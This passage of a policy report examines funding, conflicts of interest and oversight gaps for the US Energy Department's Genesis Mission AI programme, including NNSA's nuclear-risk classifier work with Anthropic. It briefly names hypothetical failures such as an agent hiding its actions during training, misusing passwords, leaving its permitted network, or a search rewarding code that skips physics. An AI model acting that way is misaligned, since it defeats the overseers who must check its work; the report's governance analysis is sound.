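| Basic energy sciences | $2,678 million | $2,146 million | About $2,780 million |
| Biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill on 22 May. The bill did not fund the new office and dropped the transfer of infrastructure money, along with a larger transfer for power plants. It gave the Office of Science $8.5 billion, far more than the administration wanted. The American Public Power Association reported that an amendment to cut the Office of Science to the requested level failed after Chuck Fleischmann, the Republican who chairs the energy subcommittee, strongly opposed it.

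Tom Cole, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, praised the bill for supporting the Mission, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, and the committee lists the Mission among the AI work that would get more money within the Office of Science. But the committee asked for more detail on programme costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. It separately told the Office of Science to assess its major projects because of rising costs and delays. The committee seems to have wanted DOE to run the Mission through an established office and to explain its costs first.

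Carl Coe, DOE's chief of staff, said in April that the department needed "a lot more" than the White House had allocated, but that it had been hard to define exactly how much. He described the total as "a bigger number than you can see", which is too vague to help appropriators much.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft much later, on 12 November, without a committee vote. Two months earlier, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) had explained why this might happen: the parties disagreed about total spending, and Senator Mitch McConnell's long absence kept the committee from holding its usual drafting sessions. According to FedScoop, the draft recommends capping Genesis-related work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million.

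The ceiling is 39% of the $1.2 billion DOE wanted, but the actual gap is larger because the $1.2 billion was for one office, on top of what the Office of Science would spend on the Genesis Mission, while the ceiling covers Genesis work in three offices. The ceiling also doesn't require DOE to spend a minimum amount on the Mission. It mainly protects other research in those offices by limiting how much DOE can add to the Mission at that research's expense.

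The weapons laboratories depend less on the outcome of this dispute because the House bill would raise NNSA's budget by about $1.7 billion, to $27.1 billion, and NNSA can probably pay for AI in weapons work from that. The science laboratories have no comparable increase.

### What a continuing resolution freezes

When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. President Trump signed the current one on 2 September 2026, and it expires on 11 December. By the end of November, Congress had not finished any of its 12 spending bills for the year. The House had passed only three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

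Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that agencies generally can't start new programmes under a stopgap funding law unless Congress grants an exception, known as an anomaly. They may also hire more slowly and delay awards. Existing Genesis Mission teams can therefore keep working, but DOE can't count on new money for the supercomputers it requested.

The small research teams' first reviews are due from late January 2027, and DOE might have to choose winners before it knows its budget for the year. The call for proposals made the number of awards depend on available appropriations, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

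In late November the White House budget office sent Congress a list of exceptions for another continuing resolution, which would last until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions exceptions for items such as submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon programme, but not for the Genesis Mission.

A delay until March would also leave the decision to a new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that they would still need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature. Both parties have supported the Mission, but the incoming leaders of the appropriations committees also want tighter limits on how the administration handles money Congress has approved.

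If Congress passed no funding bill by 11 December, a shutdown could begin the next day. Laboratories could continue some work for a time with money left over from earlier years. Most laboratory scientists are employed by a contractor, so they wouldn't automatically be furloughed with the civil servants, but the federal officials who approve contracts and awards might be.

### How much money is there?

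Officials have announced several large sums for the Mission, and many of them overlap:

| Date | Amount | What it covers | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | The American Science Cloud, ModCon and related projects | Separate DOE money |
| March 2026 | $293 million | The call for research teams | Leave out, because the awards below follow from it |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million | DOE's share of the research awards | DOE money |
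| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger projects | DOE money, possibly part of the July sum |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | Probably includes some of DOE's money |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies' computing, model access and tokens | Mostly not cash |

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of the December money went to the laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne. The July figure is Gil's, as reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and the October figure is from ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). DOE has announced about $570 million in all if Gil's figure already included the October awards, and about $730 million if it did not. Some of this money funds three-year projects, so annual spending is lower.

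Much of the $5 billion isn't new cash. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. An existing NASA dataset can be a valuable contribution, but it doesn't provide money for salaries. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million from fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion after that, according to AIP. If the $5 billion includes both sums, more than a quarter of it depends on budgets that Congress had not passed by the end of November.

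The companies' pledges also overlap. Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium had promised over $800 million by July, and partners pledged $2.4 billion in October. These add up to more than $3.2 billion, but FedScoop put the combined industry total at $2.5 billion in November, so some of the October pledges must repeat earlier ones. Their value is uncertain too. Google's part in July was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. If a company values tokens at its normal price, the gift may cost it much less than the announced amount.

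All these sums are small by the industry's standards. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly $2 billion a day. The Senate's proposed ceiling for a year of the Mission is less than the four companies would spend in six hours. Much of their spending serves customers and some has nothing to do with AI, but even a small fraction of it is far more than DOE can afford. The full $1.2 billion would have covered only a fifth of the first phase of the AI computing centre that Argonne wants private investors to finance.

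### Did DOE take the money from other science?

Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, mentions reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the Mission. Gil disputed the reports. He told FedScoop earlier in the year that DOE was using its fiscal 2026 appropriation to "launch a lot of these efforts", so at least part of the money came from the regular budget, and the dispute is over whether other research lost funding as a result.

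Some of the money for the Genesis Mission appears to have come from existing DOE funds. The Office of Science got $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, $160 million more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. A separate July 2025 budget law gave DOE $150 million to prepare laboratory data for AI and begin work on self-improving AI models for science. Even if all of both increases went to the Mission, they would cover only $310 million of the $570 million to $730 million that DOE has announced.

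Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Other DOE offices back two of the largest projects, and later budgets may pay for the final years of some awards. DOE would have funded some of this AI research even without the Genesis name. The Office of Science is still offering up to $400 million for research outside its narrower calls in fiscal 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens $400M Office of Science Funding Call for FY 2027* (2026).

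If DOE uses its fusion budget for an AI model of plasmas, the money still goes to fusion research, as Congress intended, but a plasma physicist who lost a grant to that project could reasonably call it diversion. DOE can usually make such choices within a budget line, but it normally has to consult the appropriations committees to move a large amount between lines.

The fiscal 2027 request would have made the trade much more obvious. It contained no money for the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which uses instruments around the world to collect the kind of data on clouds and sunlight that an AI weather or climate model needs. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, welcomed the Genesis awards but worried that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation,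 which paid for decades of the research behind today's AI, by 55%.

Congress has so far prevented most of these cuts. It largely ignored similar requests for fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The House bill for 2027 restores most of the money for biological and environmental research.

### What Congress can stop

Congress's strongest power over the laboratories' AI is its ability to set conditions on spending in an appropriations bill. It could bar DOE from spending money on a training run above a certain size until outside experts had reviewed the safety plan, or withhold part of a programme's budget until DOE delivered a report. The September continuing resolution included a limit of this general kind. Until 11 December, it barred the White House budget office from finishing new rules that would give political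 appointees more influence over certain federal grants.

Hearings are a weaker but quicker way for Congress to steer the work. Gil testified about the Mission in December 2025, less than three weeks after the executive order. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not appear before the House Science Committee until June 2026, 16 months after he took office. MeriTalk reported that in July the White House announced the $5 billion nearly an hour before Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to the same committee. That left members little time to find out how much of the money was new.

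Auditors can study records for months, much longer than a committee hearing lasts, but they can only recommend changes. For example, DOE's inspector general had asked for a comprehensive framework, but the department's generative AI policy exempts research. Appropriators could make the department's next budget depend on a better response to that request.

To steer the work through funding, Congress needs information from the people who do it. In November President Trump directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. If the directive covers these contractors, a committee that asks Argonne about a failed safety test may have to wait for the White House before it gets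 an answer, and laboratory staff may be less willing to talk informally.

### What the yearly cycle rewards

Managers who must ask Congress for money every year need something to show. Coe said DOE would demonstrate the platform at the White House and in Congress because "people just need to see it, to feel it". A scientist who logs in and designs a battery material in ten minutes will impress a senator much more easily than two months of tests that found no way to make an agent misuse its passwords, even if the tests were more important. A manager with a budget hearing in spring therefore has a reason to finish the demonstration before the tests.

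Free computing eases the pressure on DOE's budget, but it weakens Congress's control because it doesn't need an appropriation. The $2.5 billion from companies is more than five times the Senate's proposed ceiling. Free computing can also leave scientists dependent on a supplier. If a team builds its software around one company's model and the credits run out, the team has to pay the normal price or rewrite the software. Access can also end for political reasons, as it did with Anthropic, one of the Mission's first industry collaborators, which was no longer on the public list by mid-March 2026.

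The Mission rests mainly on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Gil told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it needed more research money and a bipartisan law to establish it in statute. He was discussing this with members of both chambers. In November he was still urging Congress to make the decade-long programme "their own".

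A law would also let the authorising committees set conditions that last longer than one budget. They could require DOE to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents to Congress and publish what it spends on safety. DOE doesn't appear to have a separate budget line for AI safety. ModCon has teams for safety and model evaluation, but they share a programme budget with the people who build the models. For nuclear safety oversight, by contrast, Congress gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board its own appropriation, so DOE can't cut the Board's budget to pay for a late project.

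## Who would oversee a department that both builds and judges AI?

From 1954 to 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), DOE's predecessor, had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Some of the best evidence that the AEC put promotion first came from its own laboratories.

By the late 1960s companies were building reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety came to depend on emergency cooling, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. According to a history published by the NRC, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site tested a small version of this system in late 1970 and early 1971. They heated a 9-inch mock core, let its water escape and pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core. A real core is 12 feet long,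 so the test didn't prove that a power plant's cooling would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations behind the AEC's licences.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and bad news about safety could have lost the breeder votes in Congress. The AEC had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder projects.

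Public hearings on emergency cooling began in 1972 and took up 135 days. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified that he was surprised to find specialists at Oak Ridge and the Idaho site with views close to his own. Although the laboratories had people who understood the problem, the AEC decided how to address it.

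The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but its promotional role doesn't explain all of its problems as a regulator. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff's caseload grew by about 600% while the staff grew by about 50%. An independent regulator with the same budget would have struggled too. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the AEC's regulators also imposed strict requirements that the industry opposed.

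### What the split changed

President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on 11 October 1974. One part became the NRC. The other became the Energy Research and Development Administration, which merged into DOE in 1977, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split, but for different reasons. Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly to get plants licensed faster.

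After the split, officials who wanted more reactors could no longer easily overrule the people who judged reactor safety. The NRC (2014) credits this separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", although the agency is assessing its own work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was independent, but it still missed the warning signs before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. About half of a reactor's core melted after a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson.

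The split also did not change who regulated most of the government's own nuclear sites. DOE inherited the laboratories and weapons plants, and the job of deciding whether they were safe. The FBI raided one of those plants, Rocky Flats, almost 15 years after Congress passed the law meant to separate the promoter from the regulator.

### The same conflict in AI

DOE doesn't license AI models, so its conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was. But it already has several reasons to care how a test turns out. It presents Genesis-Science-1 as its own model, and its National Nuclear Security Administration tests the models of companies that supply the Genesis Mission with free computing. The Mission also needs money from Congress, and its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

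If NNSA's experts found, a month before a budget vote, that GS1 could help someone design part of a bomb, Gil would be in much the same position as Seaborg in 1971. If the model belonged to a company instead, the Mission might lose that company's support over a harsh report. DOE would also be testing its own model's competitors if Argonne trained a frontier model on its planned Solstice machine. There is no public evidence that such pressure has changed a test result so far.

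Congress has considered giving DOE both jobs. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* summarises a failed 2024 bill that would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop advanced AI and required it to evaluate AI risks.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

NNSA's best-documented work evaluating company models is with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing whether they could get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

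NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

These figures are less reassuring about false alarms than they look. If all the errors were missed weapons prompts, the share of weapons prompts in the test, $h$, follows from

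$$(1 - 0.948)\,h = 1 - 0.962, \qquad h \approx 0.73$$

Only about 80 of 300 prompts were therefore harmless. With no errors in 80 trials, the true rate of false alarms could be almost 4%. Hardly any real conversations are about building nuclear weapons, so even at a 1% rate, harmless conversations would far outnumber dangerous ones among those flagged. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, could recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

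NNSA contributed knowledge that no company could legally get by itself, which is a strong argument for keeping it involved in testing. But it was also a possible customer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. The arrangement was also voluntary, so Anthropic decided what to do with the findings.

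### A bill to make testing mandatory

On 29 September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give DOE much more power over companies. DOE would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

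The bill doesn't set a pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in the tests. DOE would mainly produce information, including a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days. Even so, *Review* (2025), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a de facto regulatory scheme and points out that the bill provides no new money for it.

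DOE would have a conflict of interest under this bill. It would hold the weights and training data of companies whose models compete with any the laboratories train. It would also have to propose options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The laboratories would be an obvious place for a nationalised AI project, so DOE would be advising Congress on its own expansion.

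It isn't clear that a laboratory would have to submit its own model. The bill covers a "person" who develops a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal law excludes the federal government, but an operating contractor such as UChicago Argonne is a private company. If the contractor published the weights of a very large model, the bill would probably apply, and DOE would be testing a model it had paid for. The bill would almost certainly not cover a classified model for weapons research, because nobody would build it for commerce.

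A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. That month, Hawley was still urging Congress to pass it, according to Roll Call (2026).

### Who could stop a laboratory's training run?

For now, the officials with the clearest power to stop a run are the ones responsible for the Genesis Mission:

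| Who | Can they examine the model? | Can they stop the run? | Stated AI role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary | Yes | Yes, through the operating contract | Carries out the Genesis Mission |
| President and White House staff | Yes | Yes, by instructing the Secretary | Science adviser leads the Mission |
| DOE inspector general | Yes | No | None in the Mission's order |
| Government Accountability Office | Yes | No | None in the Mission's order |
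| Commerce Department's AI standards centre | If the developer agrees | No | Tests models for national security risks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | If the developer agrees | No | Assesses models' cyber abilities |
| Courts | Only as evidence in a case | Yes, if the run breaks a law | None |

The Genesis Mission order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the president within a year of the signing and every year after that. The report must cover the state of the platform, progress in connecting the laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any extra powers or support the Mission needs. The list doesn't include dangerous test results or agents that broke their rules. The Secretary could still mention them, but the report goes through the White House science adviser, who also leads the Mission, and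 the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can audit the department's AI projects under their general powers, without a special AI mandate. GAO published a framework in 2021 for auditing federal AI systems. Both offices can expose problems, but neither can stop a training run. The inspector general's job is also not very secure. President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of more than a dozen other agencies.

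The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to an independent tester. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. A national laboratory could ask for the same tests but doesn't have to.

The NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, got its role from a June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Developers of such models can then choose to work with the government before release. The order contains a promise not to "stifle this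 innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and Alston & Bird notes that it expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval. Because the order concentrates on cyber abilities, a laboratory model that was good at chemistry but poor at hacking might never be covered.

In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders come from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None comes from DOE, which gives the Force some distance from the Genesis Mission. But its announced tasks are to keep the United States ahead in AI and, within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027), to write a report on risks and opportunities, and neither requires it to review a laboratory's models.

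Courts have more power, but they would have fewer chances to use it. Nobody can sue to enforce the Genesis Mission order, so anyone who wanted to stop a training run would have to show that DOE was breaking another law and that the run was harming them. That is difficult to show if the model is still training and the details are secret.

### Would state laws reach a laboratory?

Six of the 17 laboratories are in California, New York and Illinois, three states that have passed laws on frontier AI. California's 2025 law requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about the model when they release it and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds.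 Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. This requirement could matter a great deal for Argonne if the law applied to it.

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations excludes every model the laboratories have trained so far. AuroraGPT-7B used less than a thousandth of that amount. A training run using all of Aurora would need more than five months to reach the threshold, while Solstice could reach it in under three weeks. GS1 will probably stay below it too. With 20 trillion training tokens, a model reaches 10^26 operations only if it uses about 830 billion parameters for every token, and a trillion-parameter mixture of experts normally uses a small fraction of its total. GS1 could therefore be one of the most capable open science models in the world and still be exempt from every rule that depends on this threshold.

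Low revenue may not exempt a laboratory from California's law, because the state counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward its $500 million threshold. The University of Chicago, which owns Argonne's contractor, takes in far more than that each year. Lawyers could argue over whether the legislature meant to count a non-profit university as an affiliate.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle to state regulation. States can't regulate the federal government directly or single out its contractors for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for sick workers at Hanford, a DOE site that once produced plutonium, to claim compensation. The law covered only federal contractors' employees there, so it put costs on the government that other employers didn't face.

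The frontier AI laws treat all developers alike and should pass that test. But in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which also concerned a DOE plant, the Court said that federal property used for federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation. Illinois therefore probably could not force an audit of a model that Argonne trained for DOE on its federal site. Congress could allow such audits, just as it let states fine federal agencies over hazardous waste in 1992. Arcee has no such protection from state regulation for GS1 because it will train the model on computers it found itself, but it is probably too small for the stricter rules to apply.

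### Who would pay for the harm?

Lawsuits can discipline a developer even where regulators can't, but the government would usually pay for a laboratory contractor's mistakes. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for nuclear accidents and requires DOE to cover its contractors' share. Congress was considering the act when it requested a 1957 Brookhaven study, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In that study, Brookhaven estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

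Price-Anderson covers harm from nuclear material. It would apply if an AI agent caused a release of plutonium, but not if a laboratory's model helped someone make a nerve agent. DOE's standard operating contract fills much of that gap. The department reimburses a contractor for outsiders' claims that insurance doesn't cover, as long as money is available and the contractor's senior managers didn't act in bad faith, commit wilful misconduct or fail to use prudent business judgement. A victim could still sue the contractor, but taxpayers would probably pay most of the cost.

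In 1988, Congress partly offset this protection by letting DOE fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. DOE has no comparable set of AI rules that it could fine contractors for breaking.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor is also to check the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to receive both sets of findings.

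The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, and that the companies will meet to set the standards themselves.

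DOE, its contractors and Arcee didn't sign the commitments. Nvidia did, but its signature wouldn't cover a model that Argonne trained on Nvidia's chips. So the government has asked companies to let outsiders check their controls without making the same promise for its own laboratories. It could easily make that promise, because Argonne's contractor already has a board that could appoint a committee, and DOE could write the other commitments into the operating contract.

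### Who could do the job instead?

The quickest option is to require an outside auditor by contract, because that needs no new law. A laboratory would have to let the auditor test any large model before release and publish as much of the report as classification allows. The auditor wouldn't be fully independent, because DOE or its contractor would choose it, pay it and decide whether to rehire it. Letting the inspector general choose the auditor would help, but the president can dismiss the inspector general, who therefore isn't fully independent either.

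CAISI would be a better choice for routine tests. It already examines the models that a laboratory's model would compete with, and its budget doesn't depend on the Genesis Mission. But it would need NNSA's cleared experts to judge answers about nuclear weapons, and it is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. It also couldn't require a test or block a release without a change in the law.

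The NSA could test classified models more easily because its staff have clearances and its tests are already secret. But it knows much less about chemistry and biology, and it belongs to the Defense Department, which depends on the weapons that three of the laboratories design. The public would also be unlikely to see its findings.

Congress could instead create a small expert board to review the laboratories' models and publish its advice. The board would have no product to promote and would be fairly cheap. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the closest existing example, is down to one member, so the law would need to let members stay until replacements arrive. It would also need to give the board a right to information that it could enforce in court.

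A licensing commission like the NRC would be the strongest option, because it could refuse permission for a training run. It would also be the hardest to set up. The administration opposes licences for AI, and there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, so the commission would at first have to rely heavily on judgement. It could also end up as overloaded as the AEC's regulators in the 1960s. A high compute threshold would keep the number of cases small, but it would miss dangerous specialised models, the kind the laboratories are most likely to build. The law would also have to cover federal laboratories by name, or it would repeat the gap that Congress left in 1974.

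## Would a laboratory take more risk than a company, or less?

With so little outside oversight, how much risk a developer takes depends largely on what the people in charge of a model gain by hurrying and lose in an accident. A laboratory earns nothing from an early release, so it should find it easier to wait. But the officials who sponsor the Genesis Mission want quick results, and the public can't switch to a competitor after an accident, as a company's customers can. The laboratories will probably be more careful than companies when they work with robots and chemicals, because they have binding rules for that work, but there is less reason to expect the same care in training models, where they have very few such rules.

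### The market argument

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued at Stanford in May 2026 that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" and that most businesses don't want unsafe models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). If a bank's chatbot invents account balances, the bank can switch to another company's model, so every supplier has a reason to fix such errors. Fortune made the same point about Anthropic's success with business customers under the heading "Safety leads to sales".

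Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't share that interest, make a version of it when they discuss accidents and arms races in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), market incentives can favour safety in industries such as aviation and self-driving cars, because people can tell who caused the harm and the law makes that party liable. Their example of what happens without those conditions is social media.

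AI can cause harm that is easy to trace to its developer and harm that is not. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer knows whom to sue. But if someone learns half of a poison recipe from a chatbot and the other half from a library, the victims may never find out that a model was involved, and the company that made it may not lose any sales.

Customers also want new models quickly. Amodei admitted that telling them to wait was uncomfortable when Anthropic delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has acknowledged that balancing safety and commercial pressure is difficult, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). He faced that difficulty in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, when senior safety staff warned him days before the release of Claude 3.7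 Sonnet that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create a bioweapon. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time.

### What a laboratory has instead of customers

Scientists who use a model can be very demanding. Oak Ridge connected its Frontier supercomputer to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates variations of a program for researchers to test. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oak Ridge computer scientist Oscar Hernandez said it cut some work on scientific software from months or even years to days. His team had to set the goals carefully and reward correct results, because otherwise the search might have favoured a program that was fast because it skipped part of the physics. The new code must still pass rigorous tests and expert review before anyone uses it in a scientific application.

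Scientists can also stop using a bad model. Argonne's staff could choose among about 30 models in 2025, most of them from companies, so AuroraGPT had competition inside its own laboratory. But Argonne loses no revenue when a chemist switches to Llama, and the chemist has no reason to check how the developers trained either model.

Peer review catches some of the errors that users miss, but it may not keep up with automated research. In *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), Emmanuel Jeannot of the French research institute Inria argues that human reviewers couldn't assess ten times as many papers as they do now. If journals used AI reviewers, somebody would have to check those too. He also thinks that automated research could lose science's independent checks. If agents built on the same foundation model propose an idea, run the experiment and analyse the result, they may all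 miss the same error, which could then enter the training data for the next model. Even good reviewers normally see only the finished paper, so they wouldn't know if an agent had tried passwords during the research.

DOE's yearly evaluation of the contractor covers more than research, but none of its eight goals is specifically about AI. Argonne's contractor got a B+ for safety in a year with several serious incidents. The grades could also discourage caution, because a manager who cancels a promising run over a worrying test result might lose marks for research without clearly gaining any for safety.

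Political sponsors mostly see what the Mission delivers. FedScoop reported that early in 2026 Gil promised to "show quite a lot of results this year". MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that in November he repeated the goal of doubling research productivity, but that he and the laboratory directors avoided tying success to any single breakthrough. Not tying success to one breakthrough makes it easier to drop a project that looks dangerous.

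The table shows who would probably notice different failures:

| Failure | A company's customers | A laboratory's users, reviewers and sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent mistakes in everyday work | Yes, and they may switch | Yes, users would |
| A plausible but false scientific result | Sometimes, if they are experts | Users or peer reviewers, if they have independent data |
| A late or disappointing product | Yes | DOE and Congress would |
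| Help for someone who wants to build a weapon | Rarely | Only if DOE asks experts to test for it |
| An agent that hides its actions during training | No | No |

Customers and scientists judge a model mainly by the work it does for them, so neither group is likely to notice the last two failures, and a developer has to look for them deliberately.

### Why a laboratory might be more careful

The strongest point in the laboratories' favour is that they don't sell models. A laboratory director who received the same warning as Dario Amodei could wait a month for more tests without losing customers to a competitor.

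Scientists' long careers may also help. Jeannot says that supervisors pass on a sense of which results to trust, and that a researcher trained in their twenties may still be teaching others thirty years later. Someone with a reputation built over that long has good reason to check a surprising result. But Jeannot fears that institutions will train fewer young scientists once agents can do their work, which would gradually remove the people best able to catch the agents' mistakes.

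The third argument is about formal review and draws on La Porte and Roberts's work on high-reliability organisations. The laboratories already employ people who write hazard analyses and stop unsafe jobs, and those people could apply the same habits to an AI agent.

None of these writers argued that DOE should train frontier models, and Jeannot openly criticizes the Mission. The laboratories also developed their formal habits around plutonium, chemicals and machinery. AuroraGPT's plan, by contrast, specified no test result that would stop the next training run.

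The short life of AI hardware is another reason to hurry, besides revenue. Jeannot points out that the hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners want to use it intensively while it is new. Argonne would be under strong pressure to do this if private investors paid $6 billion for a computing centre on its site.

### Time and China

Gil has given the clearest argument for haste. According to Liu, he said in April 2026 that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." He warned that a strategic rival could surprise the United States in ways it could not recover from, and he said China was setting the pace. If he is right, a laboratory could put the country at risk by spending six months testing a model.

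The remark was at least partly about money, though, because Gil had been discussing the government's shortage of AI supercomputers and Congress's role in paying for them. He has also called the Mission "a decade-long endeavor", according to FedScoop, and a ten-year programme has time for a few weeks of tests. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Liu that the contest with China is more a long race to spread AI through the economy than a sprint to one breakthrough. On that view, a short pause in one training run would set the country back very little.

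Gil's answer to people who worry about AI risk is less convincing. In February he acknowledged that many in the AI community were concerned about how quickly these systems were growing. He thought advances in fusion or quantum computing would win them over, and younger scientists who had grown up with AI would change the prevailing view, Broadband Breakfast reported. But people who worry that an agent will leave its permitted network want evidence about the agent's behavior, and a better fusion reactor would not provide it.

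Presidential deadlines add some pressure, but DOE has treated them flexibly. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* quotes a promise to deliver "on an ongoing basis". The weapons programme is a more serious worry. Jeannot argues that national security and industrial competitiveness set the Mission's timetable, rather than scientists' own priorities. Similarly, the Safety Board found in 2025 that DOE was putting new capabilities ahead of safety improvements in its plutonium work at Los Alamos.

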